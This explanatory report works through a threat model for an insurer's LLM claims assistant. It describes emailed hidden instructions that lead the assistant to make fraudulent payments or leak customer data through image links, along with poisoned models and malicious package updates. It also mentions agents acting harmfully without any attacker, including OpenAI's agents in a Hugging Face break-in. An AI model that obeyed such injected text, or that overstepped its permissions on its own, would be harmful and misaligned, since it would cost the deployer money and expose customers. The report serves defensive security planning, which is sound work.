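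Kato and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing classifications didn't describe the specific real-world harms each attack could cause. They were discussing academic surveys, and the criticism is only partly true of ATLAS, which has had an entry for external harms since 2022. It now divides them into harm to finances, reputation, society and users, as well as theft of intellectual property. But these are separate entries, and ATLAS doesn't systematically trace each attack to the people it would hurt.

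Counts go out of date even faster, because MITRE now publishes monthly. ATLAS had 84 techniques in November 2025 and 101 by May 2026. The AI Exchange planned to publish its own mapping to NIST's work and ATLAS before summer 2026. Anyone using such a mapping should check which release of each catalogue it covers, because MITRE also renames and regroups entries. For example, AI Agent Tool Invocation used to be called LLM Plugin Compromise.

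### What the catalogues leave out

The insurer cannot learn from any of the six catalogues how often an attack happens. A technique is graded "realised" after one incident and keeps that grade however many follow. Direct prompt injection has a higher grade than indirect prompt injection, but the indirect form succeeded far more often in Zou and colleagues' competition. If the insurer ranked its threats by maturity grade, it would put a dishonest handler ahead of a dishonest customer.

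**Severity** is missing from ATLAS as well. The tax authority's $77 million and the insurer's £400 would both count as financial harm. Like a CVSS score, a catalogue entry can't reflect one victim's set-up, so the insurer has to supply its own figures.

The lists of mitigations have a similar weakness. The OpenClaw report repeatedly lists guardrails alongside restrictions on tools, as if the two were equally good, although filters did badly in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. An insurer that installed one measure for each technique could still find that its measures tend to fail together.

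The catalogues cover **attacks between agents** unevenly. ATLAS includes prompts that copy themselves from one model to another, and malicious messages in a channel that an agent shares with several people. The OWASP list for agents also has entries for insecure communication between agents and for failures that spread through a group of them. The AI Exchange listed multi-agent systems among its priorities for 2026. The insurer can ignore most of these threats while it runs a single assistant, but not if the assistant starts to negotiate repairs with a garage's agent.

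Most of these schemes are a poor fit for threats from a system's own agents. All 16 tactics in ATLAS start from what "the adversary" is trying to do, and the AI Security Map covers attacks and misuse by people. If an analyst treated OpenAI's agents as the adversary in the Hugging Face break-in, many of the ATLAS techniques for moving through a network would describe what the agents did. But an insurer that relied only on ATLAS might never consider what its assistant could do without an attacker. The OWASP list for agents has a separate entry for rogue agents.

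The catalogues also favour attacks that people have a reason to publish. Researchers gain recognition and vendors gain customers by publishing a clever new technique, but neither gains much by reporting routine fraud, such as another false insurance claim for a broken window. A large number of entries in one area may therefore reflect researchers' interest rather than how often criminals use those attacks.

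Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), a software consultancy's assessment, recommends the catalogue mainly for its vocabulary. In the consultancy's experience, teams that lack shared terms often overlook risks or reduce security to ticking boxes. A catalogue can also encourage box-ticking if a team works through 101 techniques and stops there. The insurer's most damaging threat might come from its own payment rules and mailbox together, a combination that no public list could contain.

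## A process for mapping threats, worked through for one system

A public catalogue lists attacks that could happen to many systems. To decide which of them deserve its money, the insurer has to make a threat map of its own claims assistant, a job that security specialists call threat modelling. It can do this in ten steps:

1. List the parts of the system.
2. Draw how data move between the parts, and mark the trust boundaries.
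3. Name the possible attackers and what each would want.
4. Use a catalogue to list the routes open to them.
5. Grade the evidence for each route.
6. Estimate likelihood and consequence as ranges.
7. Note the existing measures, and look for routes with one measure or none.
8. Choose additions and test them.
9. Give each threat an owner.
10. Set a review date, and list the events that reopen the map sooner.

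A claims handler, the engineer who built the assistant, someone from IT operations and a fraud investigator should do this together, because none of them knows the whole system. The insurer's figures below are illustrative.

### Parts, data flows and trust boundaries

The inventory comes first because nobody can assess a route through a part that isn't on the list. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), a European standard, requires an inventory that also shows how the parts connect. The claims assistant's inventory includes the model, gateway, database, tools and credentials, along with less obvious items such as the exact model version, the packages the gateway installs, the text filter on incoming mail and the program that shows drafts to handlers. Suppose it also turns up a test copy of the gateway that an engineer set up a year ago.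 The copy still holds a working key and responds to anyone without requiring a login.

Forgotten parts like this have become more dangerous. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems argues in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets. AI attack tools make it practical to search any company's old interfaces and forgotten web addresses, so being obscure no longer protects a company. The insurer can close this route completely by switching off the test copy.

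A trust boundary is a line that data cross when they move from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. No Starch Press' *AI Threats*, a book chapter with a worked threat model, puts the user's browser in a low-trust zone, the interface that receives requests in a medium-trust zone, and the model and databases in a high-trust zone. An insurer that copied this scheme would be wrong to trust its model and its policy database so highly. The model runs on another company's servers, outside the insurer's control. The database is well guarded but contains letters from customers, so an instruction hidden in a letter could sit there for months before the assistant reads it. The insurer should therefore label text by who wrote it, wherever it is stored.

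Data cross a boundary in the claims assistant at six points:

- An email arrives from outside.
- The gateway sends text, including customers' details, to the model's provider.
- The model's answer comes back, and the assistant's software turns it into tool calls.
- Search results from the database join the text that the model reads.
- A draft reply appears on the handler's screen.
- Gateway updates arrive from a public software index.

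The point where the model's answer comes back deserves the closest look, because that is where the system turns the text into a payment and ordinary code can still stop the payment.

### Attackers and routes

Musser and colleagues describe a workshop whose participants expected attacks on AI to be most common where someone could clearly make money or gain a strategic advantage. For the claims assistant, this points to outside fraudsters, dishonest customers and criminals who collect keys. The list should also include people who want another customer's address, people who want free use of a model, dishonest handlers and the assistant itself.

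Attackers can also be expected to put in more effort when they could gain more. The No Starch Press chapter describes criminals who set up a fake hotel, with a lobby and room service, to get into guests' computers through the Wi-Fi. About a year later, they used a chief executive's mailbox to order transfers worth millions of dollars. An attacker wouldn't go to that much trouble for a £400 claim, but might do so for the key to the insurer's payment system.

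To find the routes, the insurer needs a catalogue short enough to work through in an afternoon. The same chapter sorts the tactics in MITRE ATLAS into six broader groups: attacks on data, on the model, on the supply chain, on infrastructure, on outputs and applications, and on operators and governance. Six groups at six crossing points give 36 combinations. The team can dismiss many combinations, such as attacks on training data at the handler's screen, in a sentence. It should write down the reason each time, because a later change to the system may invalidate it.

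A list of example attacks can't replace this exercise. ETSI's standard says that threat modelling should address AI-specific attacks, and it names data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. The last two reveal information about a model's training data. An insurer that checked only for those three would miss the attack in which an email triggers a payment.

### Evidence and estimates

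The insurer can grade the evidence for each route. A route is "observed" if attackers have used it on a comparable system, "demonstrated" if researchers have used it on a real product, "experimental" if it has worked only under test conditions, and "reasoned" if nobody has shown it to work. The insurer should keep this grade separate from the likelihood, because an attack can be well documented and still rare.

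The likelihood of most threats is so uncertain that a single number would be misleading. For the email route, suppose the team is 90 per cent confident that the insurer will receive between 20 and 1,000 malicious emails a year, and 90 per cent confident that between 0.5 and 5 per cent of them will succeed. Multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends gives 0.1 to 50 successful attacks a year. That range is too wide, because both guesses are unlikely to be at the same extreme. If the errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the 90 per cent range for the product is

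$$\sqrt{a_1 b_1 a_2 b_2}\;\times\; e^{\pm\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\ln^2(b_1/a_1)+\ln^2(b_2/a_2)}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the low and high ends of each guess. This gives a middle value of 2.2 successes a year and a range from about 0.2 to 22. The average is higher than the middle value, at about six a year, because the bad years are much further from the middle than the good ones.

The consequence also needs a range. One success costs up to £400, the most the assistant can pay by itself. But an email that has worked once will probably work again. If a fraudster repeats it 100 times over a weekend, when nobody is watching, the insurer loses up to £40,000.

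### The threat table

The finished map could look like this. All of its numbers are illustrative.

| Threat | Best evidence | Successes a year | Cost of each | Measures now | Additions and owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster emails hidden instructions to get a payment | Experimental, with attempts seen on web pages | 0.2–22 | £400, or £40,000 in a bad weekend | Text filter, model's training | Limit on automatic payments (head of claims) |
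| Data thief emails instructions that put customers' details into an image link | Demonstrated | 0.01–0.5 | £2,000–£100,000 | Text filter, model's training | Plain-text drafts (software lead) |
| Criminals publish a malicious gateway update to steal keys | Observed | 0.01–0.1 | £20,000–£500,000 | None | Pinned versions, payment key on another machine (IT operations lead) |
| Intruder uses the gateway and runs up the model bill | Observed on decoy servers | 0.1–3 | £500–£20,000 | Login, but not on the test copy | Test copy switched off, spending limit (IT operations lead) |
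| Assistant pays a wrong claim without any attacker | Harmful actions observed in other agents | 1–20 | Up to £400 | None | Limit on automatic payments, weekly check of a sample (head of claims) |
| Someone has poisoned the model's training data | Experimental | No basis for an estimate | Depends on the planted behaviour | Developer's own checks | Request for evidence from the developer (purchasing manager) |

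Allied cyber agencies use the term "denial-of-wallet attack" for a deliberate attempt to run up an AI bill. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* reports that, in their October 2026 guidance, the agencies also describe an unusual jump in use as a possible sign of data theft. The spending limit's alert may therefore help the insurer notice other threats.

The insurer already has two measures against each of the two email threats, but both check the wording of a text, so the insurer should count them as little more than one. It has no measure against malicious gateway updates.

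The estimates are too rough to rank the threats. Multiplying the ends of the ranges gives a yearly loss between £200 and £50,000 for malicious updates and between £20 and £50,000 for the data leak. The insurer can still make three changes immediately, since showing drafts as plain text, pinning the gateway's version and switching off the test copy would each take a few hours.

### One decision that the map changes

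The insurer had planned to buy a second text filter for its email. Based on the map, it could compare that filter with a limit on what the assistant can pay. Suppose the insurer expects six isolated frauds a year, at £400 each, and a 10 per cent chance each year of one bad weekend that loses £40,000. Its expected yearly loss is then £2,400 plus £4,000, or £6,400.

A second filter costs £2,000 a year and wrongly stops 1 per cent of the 10,000 emails that arrive each month. Releasing those emails takes three minutes each, which at £30 an hour costs another £1,800 a year. Since the new filter works much like the old one, we assume it stops 30 per cent of the attacks that now succeed. A £40 limit per payment would send 200 honest claims a month to the handlers, at a cost of £3,600 a year. Limiting automatic payments to £2,000 a day would affect honest customers only on unusually busy days, such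 as after a storm, and would cost about £300 a year in handlers' time.

| Option | Expected fraud loss | Running cost | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | £6,400 | £0 | £6,400 |
| Second text filter | £4,480 | £3,800 | £8,280 |
| £40 limit per payment | £640 | £3,600 | £4,240 |
| £2,000 limit per day | £2,800 | £300 | £3,100 |

The daily limit is the cheapest option overall, and the filter is more expensive than doing nothing. Even a filter that stopped every attack would cost £3,800 a year, more than the total for the daily limit. The result doesn't depend much on the 10 per cent guess, because the daily limit pays for itself if the chance of a bad weekend is above about 1 per cent a year.

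The daily limit does not stop a fraudster who takes £400 every few weeks, so the head of claims also checks a sample of payments each week. If the checks suggest more than ten isolated frauds a year, adding the £40 limit would pay for itself too. The insurer can note in the map that exceeding this number is a reason to reopen the decision.

### Tests, owners and review dates

Each addition needs a test that could show it failing. The software lead can send the assistant an email designed to make it put a harmless image from the insurer's own test server in a draft, then check whether the server receives a request. IT operations can give the gateway's installer a package with one byte changed, which the installer should reject. To test the daily limit, the team can run a copy of the system with a dummy payment account and request 100 payments in an hour.

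The team also has to decide in advance what happens when someone raises an alarm. Roth points out that an alert can arrive in seconds, but the decision to switch off a working system can take an hour. The insurer could let the software suspend automatic payments by itself and require a person to restart them. A false alarm would then delay some small claims until morning.

Each threat's owner should be one person, because people in a department can easily assume that someone else is dealing with the problem. Even threats that only the model's developer can reduce need an owner at the insurer. ETSI recommends that when an outside party is responsible for a risk, the deployer get assurance from that party that it can address the risk. In the table, the purchasing manager has to ask for that assurance and record the answer, or the lack of one.

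The insurer could review the whole map every six months. Some events should reopen it immediately:

- The provider changes the model version.
- The insurer gives the assistant a new tool, data source or setting.
- The KEV catalogue gains an entry for an installed component.
- An incident report describes a route that the map lacks.
- The insurer's own checks find more fraud than the map predicted.

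ETSI's standard already requires developers and deployers to address the risks of any new or changed setting. The rule is sensible because raising the assistant's payment limit takes only a minute but changes two rows of the table.

### What the developer and the deployer must tell each other

The insurer can't fill in the rows about the model without information from its developer. ETSI's standard describes much of this hand-over. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and it calls the deployer a "System Operator".

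| Information | From | To | Status in ETSI's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats that the developer can't resolve | Model's developer | Insurer | Required |
| Notice of security updates | Model's developer | Insurer | Required |
| Findings from security tests | Model's developer | Insurer | Recommended |
| Help with evaluating a changed model | Model's developer | Insurer | Recommended |
| Sources of training data, guardrails and likely failures | Model's developer | Insurer | Recommended |
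| Unresolved threats, in terms that staff can understand | Insurer | Claims handlers | Required |
| Attacks that got past the model | Insurer | Model's developer | Not covered |

The insurer can use test findings only if it knows the conditions of the test. The developer should state how many attempts the attacker had, what the attacker could see, which safeguards were on and which version it tested. Without those details, the insurer can't use a statement such as "our model resists prompt injection" in its map.

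The insurer needs advance notice when the provider changes the model version. ETSI suggests preview access and versioned interfaces, which let a customer keep using the old model while testing the new one. If the provider replaced the model without notice and the new one followed instructions in emails slightly more often, the insurer would find out through its losses. With two weeks of overlap, it could run its stored test attacks on both versions before switching.

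The standard does not require a deployer to report attacks to the developer, so the insurer and its provider should put that requirement in their contract. A good report would include the full text of the email, the model version, the assistant's standing instructions, the tools it had and the calls it made. The insurer would first have to remove customers' personal details. The developer could then use the email in training and warn other customers.

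The division also depends on who built which parts. ETSI counts anyone who creates or adapts an AI system as a developer. The insurer assembled the claims assistant from a rented model and other parts, so it is probably both developer and deployer under the standard. It therefore has to keep its own audit trail for the assistant. The standard also recommends logging changes to the system prompt, which only the insurer could do.

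Investigating an incident may require records from both the AI provider and the deployer. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, notes that the provider holds the logs of what an agent did, while the deployer holds the audit logs of its own systems. He works for a security vendor and is giving an opinion, but the insurer could face this problem. Its payment system records that £400 left the account. If the explanation is in the provider's logs and the provider deletes them after 30 days, nobody may ever find it. The contract should state how long each side keeps its records and how quickly it hands them over.

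### Keeping the map current

Threat intelligence is information about attackers and their methods that helps others prepare for attacks. It includes indicators of compromise, which are traces that suggest somebody has attacked a system. After the LiteLLM attack, for example, the insurer could search its network records for the domain that received the stolen keys. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* lists similar indicators for AI, including the digital fingerprints of malicious model files from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

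This works less well for emails with hidden instructions. An ordinary fingerprint, or hash, identifies only an exact copy, so a fraudster can avoid a match by adding a comma. The paper proposes adapting similarity hashes from malware analysis, which give similar files similar fingerprints. That could help the insurer recognise reworded copies of a known attack, but probably not a new trick. An honest customer who quotes a scam email to report it might trigger the alarm.

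Public databases are of limited help. According to the paper, AVID, the register of AI flaws, listed 40 vulnerabilities in March 2026, all with identifiers from 2022 or 2023. The AI Incident Database had 1,366 incidents, based on 5,499 reports. Its entries reliably give a title, a date and the organisation involved, but contributors often leave the optional fields on causes and attackers empty. The insurer could therefore learn from the database that a bank's AI system had failed, but not which row of its own map to change.

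An official notice can be a reason to update an existing row rather than add one. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports an alert of 30 November from the US agency CISA about AI programs, such as Cairn, that carry out intrusions. CISA said that these tools don't change the techniques attackers use or the flaws they target, but let attackers reach more organisations, faster and by more routes. The insurer doesn't need a new row for this, but it should raise the estimated likelihood of intrusions through the gateway and check whether its response is fast enough.

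Companies could learn most from each other's incidents, and Musser and colleagues recommended in 2023 that deployers arrange to share information about them. But a company that reports an attack admits a weakness, may expose customers' data, and mostly helps its competitors. An incident may also involve several companies, each with part of the evidence. Participants at a workshop of more than 400 people asked for clear responsibilities across vendors and access to useful evidence, according to MeriTalk's summary, *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

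Victims may also receive notice late. In one case Parnes cites, it took 84 days. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends that organisations coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. These voluntary practices may also apply to deployers of highly capable agents.

### Rules and guidance in December 2026

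The EU's Cyber Resilience Act already imposes reporting duties. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU have had to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page gives the deadlines:

| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
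| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Full notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available | Within a month |

*Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a move from mostly voluntary sharing to a legal duty. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* page says that "all entities" must now report, but the Commission refers only to manufacturers. The insurer uses its assistant in its own business and doesn't sell it, so it would not have to report a fraudulent email under this Act.

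The gateway's makers may have such a duty. According to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, organisations that act as open-source software stewards must report to the extent that they are involved in developing such products. TechTarget notes that severe incidents include introducing malicious code into a product, so a repeat of the LiteLLM attack could qualify. A model offered only as an online service might not count as a product.

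The insurer shouldn't rely on these reports for its own warnings, because they go to national response teams and ENISA, and the first team to receive one may delay passing it to other countries on security grounds. Many producers may also not know their duties. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026), an article by a security vendor, cites an industry survey in which 66 per cent of software producers were unfamiliar with the Act. The Act's full technical requirements for products take effect in December 2027.

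Article 15 of the EU's AI Act addresses AI systems more directly. It requires high-risk systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities, and its examples include data poisoning and inputs designed to deceive a model. But the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The listed uses include risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not the handling of household claims, so Article 15 would probably not cover the claims assistant even after those dates.

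ETSI's standard is therefore the most detailed text that the insurer can use now. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. A customer or a regulator could ask the insurer to follow it, although it is not a law. Besides the inventory and the hand-over, it requires deployers to test a system before use, to log what the system and its users do, and to give the system only the permissions on other systems that it needs for its job. Under the last rule, the insurer would have to justify letting an assistant search every customer's record when it needs only the sender's.

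US guidance on security controls is less complete. NIST's SP 800-53 is a general catalogue of about 1,000 security controls, and NIST is selecting and adapting controls from it for five kinds of AI use. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* uses the term "super intelligence", which a presidential order of September 2026 required US agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". One of the five selections will cover single agents and so would suit the claims assistant. By early December 2026, however, NIST had published only a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI. It had originally aimed to release a first public draft in early fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025.

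NIST (2026) has also published a draft update of its taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev et al., 2025). The draft focuses on attacks on agents, and NIST is accepting comments until 18 December. The insurer can borrow ideas from these drafts, but it should expect details to change.

The most relevant official advice for its main decision is the joint guidance on agents that six agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published on 1 May (CISA, 2026). According to TechInformed, the agencies warn against giving agents broad or unrestricted access and advise organisations to start with low-risk tasks. The guidance also covers harm from an agent's own behaviour (NCSC-NZ, *Joint Guidance*), which supports including the assistant's mistakes in the threat table.

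TinyFish quotes advice that organisations should put resilience, reversibility and containment of risk ahead of efficiency until security methods mature. The daily payment limit fits this advice. A more cautious plan would also fit it: the assistant would only draft replies for its first few months and get its payment tool later. None of this guidance is binding on the insurer.

### Does threat modelling find the threats that matter?

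There is little good evidence on how well threat maps match the attacks that later happen. A convincing study would have several teams map the same system, then compare their maps with the attacks that followed. It would take years, and victims would have to notice and report the attacks.

Evidence about the people who would map threats mostly shows that many lack the necessary knowledge. For DSIT's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), commissioned by the UK government, researchers interviewed five clients of one consultancy, in insurance, banking and the media. Some did not know that their own operations used AI or what risks this created. The others knew of the risks but had nobody with the expertise to assess them. The sample is tiny and much has changed since early 2024, but an insurer without such expertise could still produce a well-organized map that lists the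 wrong threats.

The same researchers found that published risk assessments cover the stages of an AI system's life unevenly. Their review included 22 studies that specifically discussed risks in collecting and preparing data, but only seven on distribution and maintenance. A team relying on this literature might think hard about poisoned data and overlook malicious updates.

Language models could speed up parts of the work. In *SMSI*, Radaideh and Khreis (2026), two students at the University of Ottawa, present a system that starts from a diagram of a product's parts, looks up known flaws in them, matches each flaw to an attacker's technique and recommends security controls. They tried it on an invented hospital gateway with nine software components and found 199 CVEs.

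To test the matching, they gave the language model Gemma-4 26B descriptions of 419 flaws from the KEV catalogue and a list of 214 techniques. Its first choice agreed with the experts' labels for 51.8 per cent of the flaws. The best of the simpler text-matching methods put a correct technique first in only 11.1 per cent of cases, though on a smaller test of 45 flaws. Because the model is wrong about half the time, it can suggest techniques, but an analyst still has to check them.

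These tests measure agreement with existing labels, not whether the system finds the threats that matter. In the hospital example, the number of known flaws in each part was a poor guide to the danger. The operating system had 65 and the logging component had only five, but one of those five was Log4Shell, among the most severe flaws ever recorded. The system also ranks its recommendations partly by CVSS score, which doesn't account for what a hospital would lose.

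Its starting point is an even greater limitation for the insurer. A method that begins with CVE records could find flaws in the gateway but would never find the email with white text. This result comes from one student project on an invented system. Other language-model tools could start from data flows instead and might do better.

The insurer can run two cheap checks of its own. It can hide the map from someone who has read the past year's incident reports, ask that person which attacks could have happened to the claims assistant, and see whether the map includes them. It can also have two teams make separate maps. If one team finds $n_1$ threats, the other $n_2$, and $m$ appear on both maps, a rough estimate of the total number is

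$$N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

With 12 threats on one map, 10 on the other and eight on both, the estimated total is 15. Together the teams have found 14, so about one is missing. But the formula assumes that the teams work independently and that all threats are equally easy to find. Two teams that start from the same catalogue will tend to overlook the same threats, which makes the estimate too low. So one team should start with the catalogue, and the other should start with the insurer's own payment rules and ask how each rule could lead to a loss.
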